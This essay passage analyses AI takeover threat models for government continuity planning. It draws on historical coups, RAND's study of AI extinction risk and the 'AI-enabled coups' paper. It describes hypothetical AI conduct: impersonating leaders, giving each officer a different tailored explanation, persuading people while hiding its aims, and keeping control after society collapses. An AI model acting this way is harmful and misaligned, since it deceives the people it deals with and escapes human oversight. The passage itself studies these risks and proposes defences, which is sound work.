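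One refusal may not stop the order, but it could warn other people.

Some historical cases support this argument. During the coup attempt of 20 July 1944, German district commanders telephoned both sides. Soviet troops did not storm Boris Yeltsin's headquarters in 1991. Stanislav Petrov distrusted his computer's warning in 1983 because it did not make sense to him. Local officials can also expose a false report quickly, since a police chief who hears that rebels have taken the town hall can walk over and look.

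But Cajamarca suggests that having many people involved is not enough. Quizquiz had a large garrison and plenty of local knowledge, and no computer was misleading him, yet he still protected Pizarro's three soldiers. Large numbers of people are a useful safeguard only if some of them have grounds to refuse and expect others to support them. In an army that punishes questions, the 5 per cent in the example could easily be close to zero.

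An AI might also be harder to catch than human plotters. The Valkyrie conspirators had a few telephones and could not reassure every officer who rang, whereas an AI could answer all the calls at once and give each officer a different explanation. People who checked with one another over the same network would not be giving independent opinions. Meeting in person or sending a courier would be slower but much harder to manipulate, and neither requires new technology.

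### RAND's study of extinction

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, examined a more extreme danger in May 2025. Its study, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, began from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. Michael Vermeer, the lead author, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that his team thought people might be too adaptable, numerous and dispersed for an AI to kill them all. The team then tried to disprove the hypothesis by looking for scenarios in which an AI could succeed, without considering whether it would try.

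In the nuclear scenario, an AI somehow gains the ability to launch all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. Vermeer's team concluded that some people would probably survive even this, despite the explosions, fallout and darkened skies. They found extinction extremely difficult to cause by any route but could not rule it out. ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* reports that the team considered pandemics a bigger threat than nuclear war.

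The study listed four things an AI would need to cause human extinction: the objective of doing so, control of the physical systems that posed the threat, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and the ability to keep operating after human society had collapsed. The second and third matter for continuity planning because an AI that had captured or imitated a government's leaders would already control important systems and have a way of getting people to help.

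The following month, Existential Risk Observatory, a group that works on public awareness of extinction risks, replied on LessWrong with *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*. Its main objection relevant here is that control matters more than weapons. An AI with lasting control over a population would not need to hurry or to kill everyone in one attack, and past genocides show how vulnerable people are to whoever rules them.

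The reply is right that an AI could take over a state without first killing many people, just as Pizarro took Atahualpa's empire with most of its subjects still alive. RAND's nuclear finding is therefore weak evidence about whether a government would survive. This is close to Kokotajlo's view that takeover is largely a matter of getting people to obey. But the reply depends on an AI's control lasting indefinitely, which is the hardest part to establish. The puppet emperors at Cuzco didn't secure Spanish rule for good, and an AI would also have to keep the cooperation of people who might turn against it. Neither side has direct evidence. RAND's estimates of nuclear damage draw on physical science, but its assumptions about what an AI could do are as speculative as its critics'.

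### Replacing soldiers and officials

Seizing power may not always require human cooperation. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that even dictators depend on other people today, because armies need soldiers and governments need civil servants, who can refuse to take part in an illegal seizure of power. If AI systems did their jobs and were loyal to one person, that check would disappear. The paper suggests that heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects are the most likely to try this, and that it could happen even in an established democracy.

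The failed coups of 1944 and 1991 support the historical part of this argument. The rest is a forecast about AI systems that surpass top human experts at planning, weapons development and cyber operations, and it assumes that governments would let such systems replace enough people to matter.

In the earlier example, an order that needed 50 people had a 92 per cent chance of meeting at least one refusal. If AI systems replaced all but ten of those people, the chance of a human refusal would fall to about 40 per cent, and with three people left it would be 14 per cent. The AI systems might refuse illegal orders too, perhaps more reliably than frightened conscripts, if their developers had trained them to. But thousands of copies of one model would not be independent checks, because an argument or a hidden flaw that led one copy to obey an illegal order would probably lead the rest to obey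 it too.

Change may come more slowly because armies have to fit new tools into training and routine. Perry World House argues that this takes years and matters more than the abilities of any particular model. Slow adoption gives governments time to decide which jobs should stay with people, though armies may adopt new systems much faster in wartime.

Most continuity measures would do nothing about a lawful leader who used AI to seize more power. The leader would be alive and free and would have the right codes, so no successor would take over and every order would appear genuine. A legislature could require human officers from separate institutions to approve any order to use automated forces inside the country, and require equipment that would not work without their approval. Three or four such officers would be easier to pressure than an army of conscripts, so they would need secure jobs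 and a court they could turn to if the leader tried to dismiss them.
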